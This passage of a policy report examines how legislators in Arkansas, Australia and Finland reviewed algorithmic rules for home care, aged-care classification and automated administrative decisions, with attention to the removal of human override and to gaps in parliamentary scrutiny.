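A temporary approval would have suited Arkansas. White had told the health committees that the department hoped to replace the algorithm on 1 January, 102 days after the rule became final. If the rule had lasted 120 days, as an emergency rule does, it would have covered that gap and then expired, and the department would have had to deliver the replacement or return to explain why it hadn't. The subcommittee could not amend the rule, so it could not impose an expiry date. It could have asked the department to add one, but no such request appears in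 the newspaper's reports.

### What the witnesses knew

The rule showed how many hours of care each group would receive, but not how those hours would affect recipients' daily lives. At a later hearing, De Liban described clients who refused water after five in the afternoon because they would otherwise lie in a soiled nappy until a carer came in the morning. He also knew of two people who had entered institutions because their care was reduced, an outcome the programme existed to prevent. Legal Aid's guide cites a state estimate that the services specific to ARChoices cost about $8,500 a person on average, compared with $47,600 for those specific to a nursing home.

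Witnesses also showed that the right of appeal gave little protection. Representative Jack Ladyman had seen figures showing that only 9 of 281 appeals (about 3 per cent) had succeeded in two years. Thomas Nichols, a lawyer for disabled people, explained that recipients could win only by showing that the department's notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. Doctors and nurses had testified that a patient would probably die without more care, and the patient had still lost. Appeals checked the inputs to the formula but not whether the result was enough for the person to live on, so the low success rate did not show that the algorithm was nearly always right.

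Legislators could not answer Hammer's questions about spending and fairness from testimony. About 175 people had complained to Legal Aid, but those who had gained hours had no reason to call. Members needed a table of gains and losses by type of disability, and the cost of returning to the old hours, to judge the formula as a whole. The department could have compiled this from its own records at any time after the cuts began. Without it, legislators knew that the formula was failing some severely disabled people, but not how many or what it would cost to help them.

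### Whether the hearings ended the algorithm

The algorithm was gone by the new year, which may make the legislators' criticism look like an effective use of their power. TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025), written from the Legal Aid side, credits the legislature with telling the state to get rid of it.

The hearings cannot have prompted the department's plan to replace the algorithm, which already existed when White announced it at the hearing on 13 September, before the committees voted. They did not bring the replacement forward either, since the department introduced it on the date he gave. They may have made it harder for the department to drop the plan. They may also have influenced the details, since White said that the department was still considering how much flexibility to allow, and the final version let recipients request a temporary increase in exceptional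 circumstances. But the litigation probably did more than the committees to end the algorithm. The department had been under pressure from lawsuits for almost two years, and the September hearing took place only because Griffen had required a properly adopted rule.

The replacement estimated how many minutes of help a person needed with each task, such as dressing or bathing, and added them up. It also capped the yearly cost of each person's care. The table converts the caps into hours, assuming for illustration that care costs $18 an hour. The last column adds a separate Medicaid benefit of up to 64 hours a month.

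| Extensive or total help needed with | Yearly cap | Hours a day under the cap | Hours a day with the separate benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, eating and using the toilet | $30,000 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Two of these | $20,000 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| One or none | $5,000 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

The top figure is close to De Liban's estimate of six and a half hours, which is an hour more than under the algorithm but still less than before 2016. The largest drop is from the middle level to the lowest. Someone whom an assessor judged to need slightly less help with eating could move down that level and lose $15,000 of care a year, or more than two hours a day.

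The health committees reviewed these rules on 10 December without objection. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that Senator Missy Irvin, who thought the department had tried to meet the criticisms, asked De Liban, "At what point are you going to be satisfied?" The department expected the changes to save $7.8 million on home care in the first full year. Senator Bill Sample, a chairman of the Legislative Council, tried and failed to block the rules in the subcommittee on 20 December. The full Council approved them the next day in a divided voice vote, and Sample told the newspaper, "We just didn't have the votes." Rejecting the rules was again unattractive because it would presumably have left the old algorithm in force.

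The newspaper's reports of these December meetings describe arguments about the caps and about payments to assisted-living homes, but mention no estimate of how many people would no longer qualify for ARChoices. TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, covering 2019 to 2023, reports that the new system found 30 per cent of people on the programme ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Recipients sued individual officials, and the state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process.

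### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The state still uses a scored assessment to decide who qualifies for ARChoices. In *Updates from Aging & Adult Services*, a set of slides for care providers, department officials Hill and Inman (2025) acknowledge that the programme's budgets fall "significantly short" of what the state spends on institutional care. They announced a redesign that would bring the caps, last set in 2021, into line with those costs. De Liban had asked for higher caps in 2018.

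The thresholds behind the assessment are also public. *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (Hill, 2025), a proposed rule, sets out the scores that make someone eligible and those that separate three levels of need. For example, a person reaches the top level only with high scores for moving, eating and using the toilet. A later version, the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Notice of Rule Making*, states that these processes were "already in practice" but missing from the assessment manual. The department may have published some of them elsewhere, but the omission is odd because the department had already lost a lawsuit for failing to explain a new assessment method to the public.

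The same proposal shows what legislators can do when refusal does little harm. It would have changed how about 17,000 people qualified for a separate personal-care benefit and given their doctors a role held by an outside contractor. KUAF's *Lawmakers question Medicaid in-home care eligibility proposal* reports that Irvin objected in early 2026 that doctors would find it hard to refuse patients who could go to another practice. The department withdrew the proposal for revision. The existing arrangements continued in the meantime, so nobody had to go without care. In the version published in June 2026, the contractor would first check each person's medical condition against insurance claims, which partly meets Irvin's objection. Legislators were asking for tighter control of spending this time, which may have made it easier for the department to agree.

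## Australia's aged-care algorithm and the rule the Senate did not see

Like the Arkansas algorithm, Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool turns an assessor's answers into a level of home care that the assessor cannot change. It took on this role on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and a home-care programme called Support at Home began. The Senate, the upper house of Parliament, had received the scoring table on 27 October as part of a long set of ministerial rules. On 31 October, without a vote in Parliament, the health department issued a new version of its assessment manual that told assessors to accept the tool's result.

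### How the tool sets a level of care

An assessor interviews the older person, by telephone in about a quarter of cases, and enters the answers into the tool. A complex assessment can take three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report of a Senate hearing in 2026. Assessors can also write notes on the person's circumstances. These notes help assessors draw up a support plan afterwards, but the algorithm does not use them.

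The algorithm combines three measures, which appear in the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025):

- The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48. A low score means that the person needs a lot of help with everyday tasks.
- The needs met score runs from 0 to 36. A low score means that the person's current support leaves many needs unmet.
- Compounding factors are the person's scores on questions about cognition and medication, social circumstances, continence, the carer's situation, mental health and frailty. The algorithm treats them as either significant or not.

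The table shows the level each combination produces. "Basic" stands for the Commonwealth Home Support Program, for people who need the least help, and level 8 is the highest level of Support at Home.

| Functional independence | Needs met | Without significant compounding factors | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Any score | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Basic | Level 1 |
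| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

Compounding factors such as dementia, depression and frailty can together add at most one level, unless they also lower the first two scores. A person with an independence score of 42 or more gets the basic programme however serious these problems are.

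A second calculation sets the person's place in the queue for Support at Home. A person gets one point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person, being homeless or at risk of homelessness, and having waited more than six months in a rural or remote area. An urgent need for care adds two points. The "urgent" category requires five points, "high" four and "medium" two.

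An urgent need therefore does not by itself make a case urgent. Suppose a man with a fast-moving illness lives with his wife in Sydney and has no cognitive impairment. Even if the tool classes his need as urgent, it gives him two points and puts him in the medium category. Someone with no urgent need who lives alone and has a cognitive impairment would be in the same category.

### Which document held which rule

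| Layer | What it settles | Who writes it | The Senate's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged Care Act 2024 | Officials must classify people by the criteria in the Rules, and may automate the decision | Parliament | Amend, approve or reject |
| Aged Care Rules 2025 | The scores for each level, the questions that count as compounding factors, and the priority points | Minister | Disallow within a time limit |
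| Statement on automated actions | Which decisions the department automates | Department | No vote |
| Equations in the algorithm | When compounding factors are significant | Department | No vote |
| Assessment manual and user guides | When assessors may change the result | Department | No vote |

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administrative actions* explains that the Act requires the department to publish the statement. The text itself, *Statement on automated administration actions*, lists decisions on classification, priority and the allocation of places. It says that an algorithm classifies people for ongoing home support, but does not say whether staff can depart from the result.

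The Rules require assessors to follow the Aged Care Assessment Manual. The manual therefore has some legal force, although the department writes it and can issue a new version at any time. EU lawmakers similarly left the risk indicators for ETIAS to the border agency.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, shows how the ban reached assessors. When Support at Home began, the software still had an override function, which prompted users for a reason. The new manual let staff use it to recommend short-term or residential care, but not "to alter an individual's ongoing home support classification". The department planned to monitor overrides and follow up with assessors' employers. Officials were circulating an email headed "Dot points on override"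 on 14 October, 13 days before the minister's Rules reached the Senate.

### Whether the law itself forbids override

In *Senate Speech* on 11 March 2026, Senator Paul Scarr traced the ban on overrides to page 37 of a user guide for assessors. The guide cited section 81-10 of the Rules, which contains the scoring table, but Scarr found no reference to override there. He sits on the Senate committee that examines such rules, and said that when the Rules went before the committee "there was no suggestion" of guidelines preventing override.

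Scarr was right about the text, which neither allows nor forbids override in its sections on assessment, classification and priority. Yet The Medical Republic reported that legislation forbids it, and a senior official, Julia Atkinson, told the hearing the same. According to the reasoning in the internal papers, the Act requires officials to classify people by the criteria in the Rules. Those criteria assign each combination of scores to a single level, so an official who moved someone with level 3 scores to level 4 would be breaking the Rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

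This reasoning is convincing for the two scores but weaker for the compounding factors. For residential care, the Rules cite a scientific study from which officials must derive the test of when such factors are significant, but for home support they list the relevant questions without citing a study. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official acknowledged that the equations for this third step were "not specified in the Rules". A lawyer could have argued that the word "significant" let assessors use some judgment, which could change the outcome by up to one level of care, but the department used an equation instead.

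So the law ruled out overrides by not providing for them, an omission that is hard to notice in a scoring table. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override function. A senator who knew of that promise would have had no reason to think the table had cancelled it.

Under the Act, the System Governor, who heads the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, can override an automated decision that is incorrect, according to the department's *Guide to Aged Care Law*. But if "incorrect" means inconsistent with the scoring table, this power would not help a person whose scores are accurate but whose level of care is too low. The government seems to have read it that way, since it later promised new legislation to let the System Governor use discretion in such cases.

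### What the Senate's committees examined

Either house of the Australian Parliament can disallow most ministerial rules, in whole or in part. A member has 15 sitting days after the rules arrive to propose disallowing them, and if the house doesn't deal with the proposal within another 15, the rules lapse. Delay therefore hurts the government, whereas under the British negative procedure it helps. The government also has no majority in the Senate. On paper, this was one of the strongest vetoes among the cases so far.

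Using it would have been disruptive. The minister made the Rules on 23 September 2025, and the new system was due to start five days after they reached the Senate. The Rules are 666 pages long, according to Inside Ageing's *Final Aged Care Rules 2025 released ahead of reforms*, and cover everything from complaints to the pricing of care. Senators could have struck out the scoring table alone, but that would have left the department with no criteria for classifying new applicants. However, the department had been publishing the Rules in stages since October 2024, so senators had more time than these dates suggest.

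Another Senate committee, the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills, had warned about this way of legislating a year earlier. The committee, which also included Scarr, checks whether bills make people's rights depend on ill-defined official powers or leave too much to ministers. In its *Scrutiny Digest 13 of 2024* (2024), it objected that the Aged Care Bill left "large elements of this scheme" to delegated legislation without sufficient explanation. It accepted that a scheme of this size needed some flexibility, and passed its concerns to the committee on delegated legislation. Its *Bills List 2024* (2024) shows that it also raised automated decision-making and an exemption from disallowance.

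The committee's warning was sound, but it did not identify the rule that later caused the trouble. The committee's opening examples were a code of conduct, quality standards, reportable incidents, privacy, the screening of care workers, and subsidies, but not classification.

Section 602(12) of the Act adds a further check by requiring the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee to begin reviewing certain rules within three months of receiving them. The committee's *Aged care* page lists 11 entries, and the classification rules are not among them. The nearest entry is Chapter 4 of the Act, on funding, but the Australian Government's *Aged Care Act 2024* (2024) places classification and priority in Chapter 2. Ageing Australia (2026), which represents care providers, confirmed in its submission that the rules made under Chapter 4 are in Chapters 7 to 10 of the Rules, whereas the scoring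 table is in Chapter 2 of the Rules.

This meant that senators had to review how the government calculates the subsidy for each level of care, but not how it decides who gets which level. The review began on 24 November 2025 (Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee, *Aged Care*, 2025), more than three weeks after the algorithm came into use. The committee would not consider individuals' experiences, and referred people with comments about home support to two other inquiries. Those inquiries could take evidence about the algorithm, but it was already being used to decide people's care.

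### What came out after the launch

At the 2026 hearing, officials testified that the government had decided to remove override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. The Aged Care Bill reached Parliament that September, so the Scrutiny of Bills Committee wrote its general warning about automation after that decision and about a year before assessors received the manual that put it into effect. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes the removal as quiet and without consultation. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, had expected it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. Scarr quoted her as calling the loss of override "the worst thing the government did".

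The evidence that the algorithm worked was also thinner than the department implied. The department's talking points for the launch cited more than 22,000 assessments, but these came from a three-month trial in 2023 whose main purpose was to collect data for building the classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry, whose report is among the released papers, reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. Its remit did not include whether the system could replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry advised that it was prudent to run such systems for a period without letting them affect funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

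Taylor Fry also found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had taken the specialised tests for incontinence and depression, and that assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. The low figures for incontinence and depression are less worrying because assessors use those tests only when a person meets certain criteria. But continence, mental health and cognition all feed into the compounding factors, so the data may have been weakest for the equations that the Rules left out.

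Liao reports that another Senate hearing revealed that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the launch. The department told the Ombudsman that it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations the department cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao's report and the department's reply are compatible, because a department can fit an algorithm to a large amount of data without testing whether its results are right for new people when nobody can correct them. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that no studies show how well such assessments predict the services people need.

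The 200,000 assessments could have provided part of that test. If human officials still made the final decisions in 2024–25, as Taylor Fry understood the plan, the department could have counted how often they disagreed with the algorithm and in which direction. At the 2026 hearing, the department's officials could not say how many times staff had challenged a result.

Liao counts 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of the 989, upholding the original decision in 92 and changing or setting it aside in 132. Applicants withdrew another 215, and 102 had no legal standing. Applicants succeeded in 59 per cent of the 224 cases with a clear result, far more often than in Arkansas.

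These figures do not give the algorithm's error rate. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review, and those who did probably had stronger cases than average. But many frail people with a poor result will never have applied. Some successful reviews may also have corrected an assessor's answers rather than the algorithm. The Ombudsman's investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) had welcomed in April, did not establish how often people received an incorrect outcome either, and a year after the launch nobody had published that number.

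Scarr told the Senate about a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more support and was assessed as needing less. Scarr also quoted a newspaper interview with a 77-year-old woman who cared for her 83-year-old husband. He was "practically immobile with constant back pain", but the tool had found him ineligible for any home support, which surprised the assessor. HelloCare reports that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait that followed from the tool's assessment.

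### The government's case for consistency

The government had a serious reason for limiting discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs had received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at the top level in 2024–25, but as many as 60 per cent in some parts of the country. Differences in age and health are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pugh also argued that some people had received more money than they needed, and $4 billion of funding had accumulated unspent.

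When funding is limited, a generous decision for one person leaves less for others. The Australian National Audit Office's report *Aged care single assessment system* found that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Assessors see the person they are assessing but not those still waiting, so if they could freely override the algorithm, they would probably push funding levels up.

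But this argument supports a common starting point for all assessors more than a ban on departing from it. The software already required a reason for each override, and the department already planned to monitor overrides. The department could have allowed them, published the rate for each region, and investigated any organisation that raised far more people's results than others did. Banning overrides also doesn't remove assessors' discretion, because they can influence the result through the answers they enter. The ban may lead an assessor who thinks a result is wrong to go back and score the person as less able, which is harder to see than an override.

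### How the Senate tried to restore override

The government first made exceptions. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Later that month it allowed assessors to correct errors in a completed assessment. If the corrected result differed from the original, the assessor's manager would decide which was more appropriate, according to HelloCare, but nobody could choose a level that the algorithm had not produced.

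The opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to fully restore human override of the algorithm. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority, require more transparent decision notices, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a backdated reassessment. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July with only the governing Labor Party opposed.

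The minister, Sam Rae, claimed that the bill would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan calls both claims unsubstantiated. Costs would probably have risen, because the bill let assessors correct results only when the tool had understated a person's needs. But if restoring assessors' judgment would cost billions, they must disagree with the algorithm very often, or the government must expect them to be far too generous. Either would have been important for the Senate to know before it accepted the Rules.

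On the day of the vote, Rae promised a narrower solution. Officials who review assessments would be able to refer unusual cases to the System Governor, who could use discretion. Rae expected this to affect only a "small number of people". The bill also needed the lower house's approval, and Senator Anne Ruston, its main promoter, urged the government to bring it to a vote there.

On 18 August the Senate went further and passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. The motion, as given in the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), describes the tool as "untested, structurally flawed" and as under-assessing people with mental illness, cognitive problems and frailty. The motion had no legal force, so the algorithm remained in use.

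The department did not release the technical specifications for months, despite requests described in Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. It published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, almost a year after the launch. On 26 October, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". An official had written a year earlier that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the mathematics is fairly simple, while the Ombudsman was concerned with what the public could see. Even after the October release, it was unclear whether outside experts could reproduce a person's result.

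The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision for the algorithm's when its result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. In *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, Yesil (2026) reports that a Senate committee also called in late November for immediate legislation to allow overrides, but points out that overrides would not repair the scoring itself.

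At the start of December 2026, assessors still could not change a classification. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority rules, and plans to present the report to Parliament in the first half of 2027.

### What senators could have learned before the launch

Some of the problems that emerged in 2026 were visible in the Rules. The complaints in the August motion were about cognition, mental health and frailty, which the published table shows can add at most one level through the compounding factors. The priority points also show that a person with a fast-moving illness who lives with a partner may not reach even the "high" category. Working through one such case by hand would have taken a few minutes and given senators a reason to ask for a motor neurone disease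 pathway before November 2025. As with the British business-rates formula, nothing in the process required anyone to do this.

Senators could have learned of the override ban, the equations and the limits of the 2023 trial only from the department, because the Rules did not contain them. A few direct questions might have been enough, since most of the answers already existed. The government had decided whether to allow overrides, Taylor Fry had set out the limits of its review, and officials knew that the equations were missing from the Rules. Asking whether assessors could change a result they disagreed with would have exposed the conflict between the override ban and what the department had told assessors.

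The later hearings obtained many of these answers, along with evidence that senators could not have found by reading the rule, such as the surprise of the assessor whose client got nothing. The hearings also created enough political pressure to win several concessions, but by then senators had less leverage. In September 2025 the government had needed their votes for legislation supporting the new system, and Inside Ageing reports that it secured them by agreeing to release an extra 40,000 home-care packages by the end of the year. If senators had known about the ban, they could have demanded override as part of that deal. By July 2026 they had to pass their own bill, which needed the lower house's approval to become law.

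## Finland's Constitutional Law Committee sets limits on automated decisions

Finland's Constitutional Law Committee considered which decisions officials may leave to software. This question was more general than the one facing Australian senators, who received a scoring table and had to work out for themselves what it allowed. Between 2018 and 2023 the committee objected to several bills that would have permitted automated decisions, and its conditions shaped the general law now in force. It did not examine the formula or code of any particular system.

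### How the committee can stop a bill

Finland has no constitutional court, so most constitutional review takes place in Parliament before a bill becomes law. The members of the Constitutional Law Committee, who are ordinary members of Parliament, hear legal experts and then write an opinion for the committee handling the bill. Some of the opinion is advice, which the other committee may decline, and the rest is conditions. A bill that fails a condition can pass only by the procedure for departing from the constitution, which normally requires a two-thirds majority after an intervening election. Few ministers can wait that long, and Parliament treats the conditions as binding in practice.

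The committee can therefore insist on a change to one clause and let the rest of a bill through. British MPs cannot do this with a statutory instrument, and Arkansas legislators could not do it with the home-care rule.

### The immigration bills of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the government proposed letting the Immigration Service decide cases entirely by computer, unless the nature of the case, equal treatment, a child's interests or some other special reason required otherwise. In its opinion *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp* (2018), the Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) required a more precise clause. The bill lapsed at the 2019 election and came back in a narrower form. The new version would let the service automate a decision only if the law allowed it to decide without first hearing the person. The law allowed this when the service was granting a request that affected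 nobody else, or when a hearing was clearly unnecessary for another reason.

The committee heard ten witnesses on the second bill, half of them professors, and objected again. *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (Perustuslakivaliokunta, 2019) states that automation does not suit decisions that require an official to use wide discretion. The drafters seemed to agree, since they explained in their notes that a person would decide any case that depended on whether an applicant had enough money to live on or might endanger public order. But the clause contained no such limit, and the notes gave granting citizenship as an example of what the service might automate. As a condition, the committee required the bill either to limit automation to cases where the service granted the request and nobody else was affected, or to list the other situations that needed no discretion.

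The committee also rejected the bill's rule on who would be responsible for automated decisions. Under the Finnish constitution, officials answer personally for the legality of their actions, and anyone they harm unlawfully can seek damages and demand that they be punished. Nobody can prosecute a computer, so the bill made the agency's director general answerable for every automated decision. The committee called this "illusory and artificial". The director would have had no direct control over individual decisions, and the clause implied that nobody else in the agency was responsible. The committee advised deleting the whole provision. It wanted no more rules of this kind for single agencies until the government had studied the need for a general law.

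### How the general law came about

By then, Finnish agencies had been gradually automating decisions for decades, largely outside any debate about legal policy, according to a 2020 joint statement by the University of Helsinki and the law professor Riikka Koulu (Helsingin yliopisto, 2020). *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Hirvonen, 2022) describes how taxpayers complained to the parliamentary ombudsman about incorrect tax decisions from a fully automated process. On 20 November 2019 the deputy ombudsman found the process unlawful because no sufficiently precise law supported it. The Chancellor of Justice, who also supervises the legality of official action, reached a similar conclusion about Kela, the social insurance institution.

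Officials at the justice ministry then worked out which decisions a general law might allow to be automated. Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen (2020), in *Arviomuistio hallinnon automaattiseen päätöksentekoon liittyvistä yleislainsäädännön sääntelytarpeista*, used provisions of the Prison Act to show which kinds of rule can be written as code. The last column of the table applies the test that Parliament later adopted.

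| Kind of rule | Example from the Prison Act | Could software decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Definite rule | Leave counts towards the sentence if the prisoner returns on time | Yes |
| Rule with an open term | Time after a missed deadline still counts if the prisoner had a "compelling reason" | Only after an official has judged the reason |
| Principle | Prisons must pay special attention to the needs of those who offended when under 21 | No |

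Vainio and colleagues also objected to using learned systems, because they produce forecasts based on probabilities rather than legal assessments. They recommended allowing automation only where the result follows mechanically from the law and unambiguous facts. According to Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2022), a working group turned this recommendation into a draft law in 2021. The government sent its bill to Parliament in September 2022.

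### What the committee demanded in 2023

The government had wanted the law to be in force by the time the committee issued its opinion on 19 January 2023. According to the Swedish version, Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (2022), the tax authority was making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, and Kela was making about 200,000 on matters such as stopping or adjusting the basic unemployment allowance. Thirteen members from six parties took part in the committee's decision, and none recorded a dissent.

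They had heard eight witnesses: three ministry officials, the deputy data protection ombudsman and four legal scholars. One of the officials, Niklas Vainio, had helped write both the 2020 memorandum and the working group's proposal. No software engineer or statistician appeared, and nobody spoke for taxpayers or people on benefits.

The bill had two main parts. The first, an addition to the Administrative Procedure Act, defined which cases an agency may automate, and the Constitutional Law Committee broadly accepted it. The second, an addition to the law on information management, set out what agencies must do before and after they put a system into use. The committee found this part so unclear that neither citizens nor officials could tell what it meant for them, and made a rewrite a condition. *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp* (2022), the report of the Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta),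 which was handling the bill, shows how members responded.

| The Constitutional Law Committee's point | Force | What the Administration Committee did |
|---|---|---|
| The second part needs clear and consistent legal terms | Condition | Replaced "automated operational process" with "automatic decision procedure" |
| The law must define what agencies document | Condition | Required a record of the rules and of how they ensure equal treatment, proper investigation and reasons |
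| The test for automation rests on the agency's own prior judgment | Advice | Adjusted the wording |
| The law could refer to people's right under EU law to know in advance | Advice | Declined, but told agencies to inform people |
| Essential principles should replace technical detail | Advice | Removed several duties, including the express duty to test |

The point about the agency's own judgment was a good one, because the draft allowed automation if the agency had concluded beforehand that a case needed no individual discretion, even if that conclusion was wrong. The Administration Committee explained in its report that the case itself must need no discretion. But its amended clause still refers to the agency's "advance" assessment, so the correction is largely in the report. Finnish courts use such reports to interpret laws, but an official who reads only the act could easily miss the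 correction.

The removal of the testing duty is harder to defend. The government had proposed requiring agencies to test each procedure with suitable methods and data. Its notes cited several cases in which supervisors had traced poor or slow decisions to an unfinished computer system. The Constitutional Law Committee thought the provisions on testing, quality control and outside review rather detailed, and suggested simplifying them, partly to reduce the burden on agencies. The Administration Committee then let each agency choose how to ensure quality. It also deleted a provision under which the national Information Management Board would have reviewed agencies' decisions to put systems into use.

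Under a general duty to ensure quality, an agency short of time can now settle for something weaker than a test, although a lawyer may find such a duty tidier. An engineer among the eight witnesses might have pointed this out. The Administration Committee heard from a product owner at the tax authority, but most of its 23 witnesses came from ministries, agencies and other bodies that would have borne the burden.

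Members also had little time. A general election was due in April, and a bill not passed by then would lapse, as the immigration bill had in 2019. Parliament passed the laws on 23 February, five weeks after the opinion, and they took effect on 1 May 2023. Parliament's formal reply to the government is *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* (Eduskunta, 2022).

### What an agency may automate

Software may make the final decision only if nothing in the case requires individual discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. It must follow rules that a person wrote in advance. The Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) notes that in practice this excludes machine-learning systems from making final decisions, although officials may use them to help prepare a case.

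The Immigration Service gave two examples in its comments on the ministry's plans (Maahanmuuttovirasto (2020)). If an asylum applicant has died, disappeared or left the country, the application lapses. A computer could make that decision because there is nothing to weigh. An application also lapses if the applicant withdraws it, but the service then often has to consider removing the person from Finland, which a computer is not allowed to decide. An agency therefore cannot label a whole type of decision "automatic", and has to look for the circumstances that would require discretion.

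The law assigns responsibility for specific tasks. Someone must approve the documents that describe the rules, with a date, and check that they are lawful. The agency must also name one person to ensure quality and one to monitor it and deal with errors. It must be able to show afterwards which rules it applied in a case and where a human took part. This is better than making the director general liable for everything, because each of these people can do the job they are responsible for.

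Before using a system, the agency must issue a reasoned decision to put it into operation. It must tell everyone whose case the software decides that the decision was automated, and where to find the decision to operate the system. Unless the software granted a request that affected nobody else, the person must also be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, and software may not decide the outcome of that reconsideration. The agency must issue a new decision to operate the system if a change affects the legal conditions for automation, but not for a minor change such as the annual adjustment of amounts to an index.

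None of these documents goes to Parliament. The agency approves its own specification, and outside checks depend mainly on complaints, the courts and the supervisors of legality.

### What the committee's approach leaves out

Approving a class of systems is more practical than reviewing every rule in the tax authority's software, which Parliament could not do. One opinion covers millions of decisions a year, including decisions by systems that nobody has built yet, and a committee of legislators and lawyers is equipped to make that judgment. The limits are also worth having. Sweden simply added a provision allowing agencies to make decisions automatically, and according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, this soon proved too simple and needed repair.

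But the Finnish law only controls how agencies carry out rules, so a bad formula can meet every condition in it, and someone else has to find the defect. The British universal credit rule that counted two salaries in one month was written in advance by people and left nothing to discretion, so it would have passed the Finnish test. A claimant could have asked for a human to reconsider the result, but the official would have had to apply the same rule.

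The 2023 limits also cover only final decisions. The Constitutional Law Committee observed that agencies use software to select cases for human examination, sometimes by profiling people, and asked whether general rules should also cover these earlier stages. The Administration Committee knew of no urgent need for such rules. A machine-learning system that flags benefit claims for investigation therefore falls outside the limits as long as an official makes the final decision, though data protection law and the EU's AI Act may still restrict it.

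Koulu and the sociologist Terhi Esko criticise the preparation of the law on different grounds. They read all the statements submitted during the drafting and found citizens' views "conspicuously absent". They say the project in effect aimed to keep existing systems running. They also worry that the state relies on citizens to report its mistakes. Someone who does not understand how a computer reached a decision may not realise there is anything to complain about, and people tend to assume that computers are right.

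The lists of witnesses largely support them. The Administration Committee heard from the Taxpayers' Association and received a written statement from a child welfare organisation, so citizens' interests had some representation by then. But neither committee's list includes a group speaking for the unemployed or other benefit claimants, although Kela's automated decisions affect them directly. Such groups would hardly have opposed the ban on learned systems, but they might have made it harder to drop the testing duty.

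### Plans to widen the use of AI

At the start of December 2026, the limits on final decisions still hold, but the government wants to revisit them. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's programme promises to allow automatic official decisions made with AI. Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), a justice ministry order of 10 December, set up a study of the legal conditions for using AI at every stage of a case, from the application to the decision. An interim report is due by the end of 2026, and the study runs until the end of 2027. The ministry lists seven constitutional provisions that it will have to consider, including those on equality and officials' responsibility. It also says agencies had so far raised few concrete needs for AI in decision-making, so the demand seems to come mainly from politicians. The next parliamentary election is due in April 2027,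 so a new government and a committee with new members will probably handle any resulting bill.

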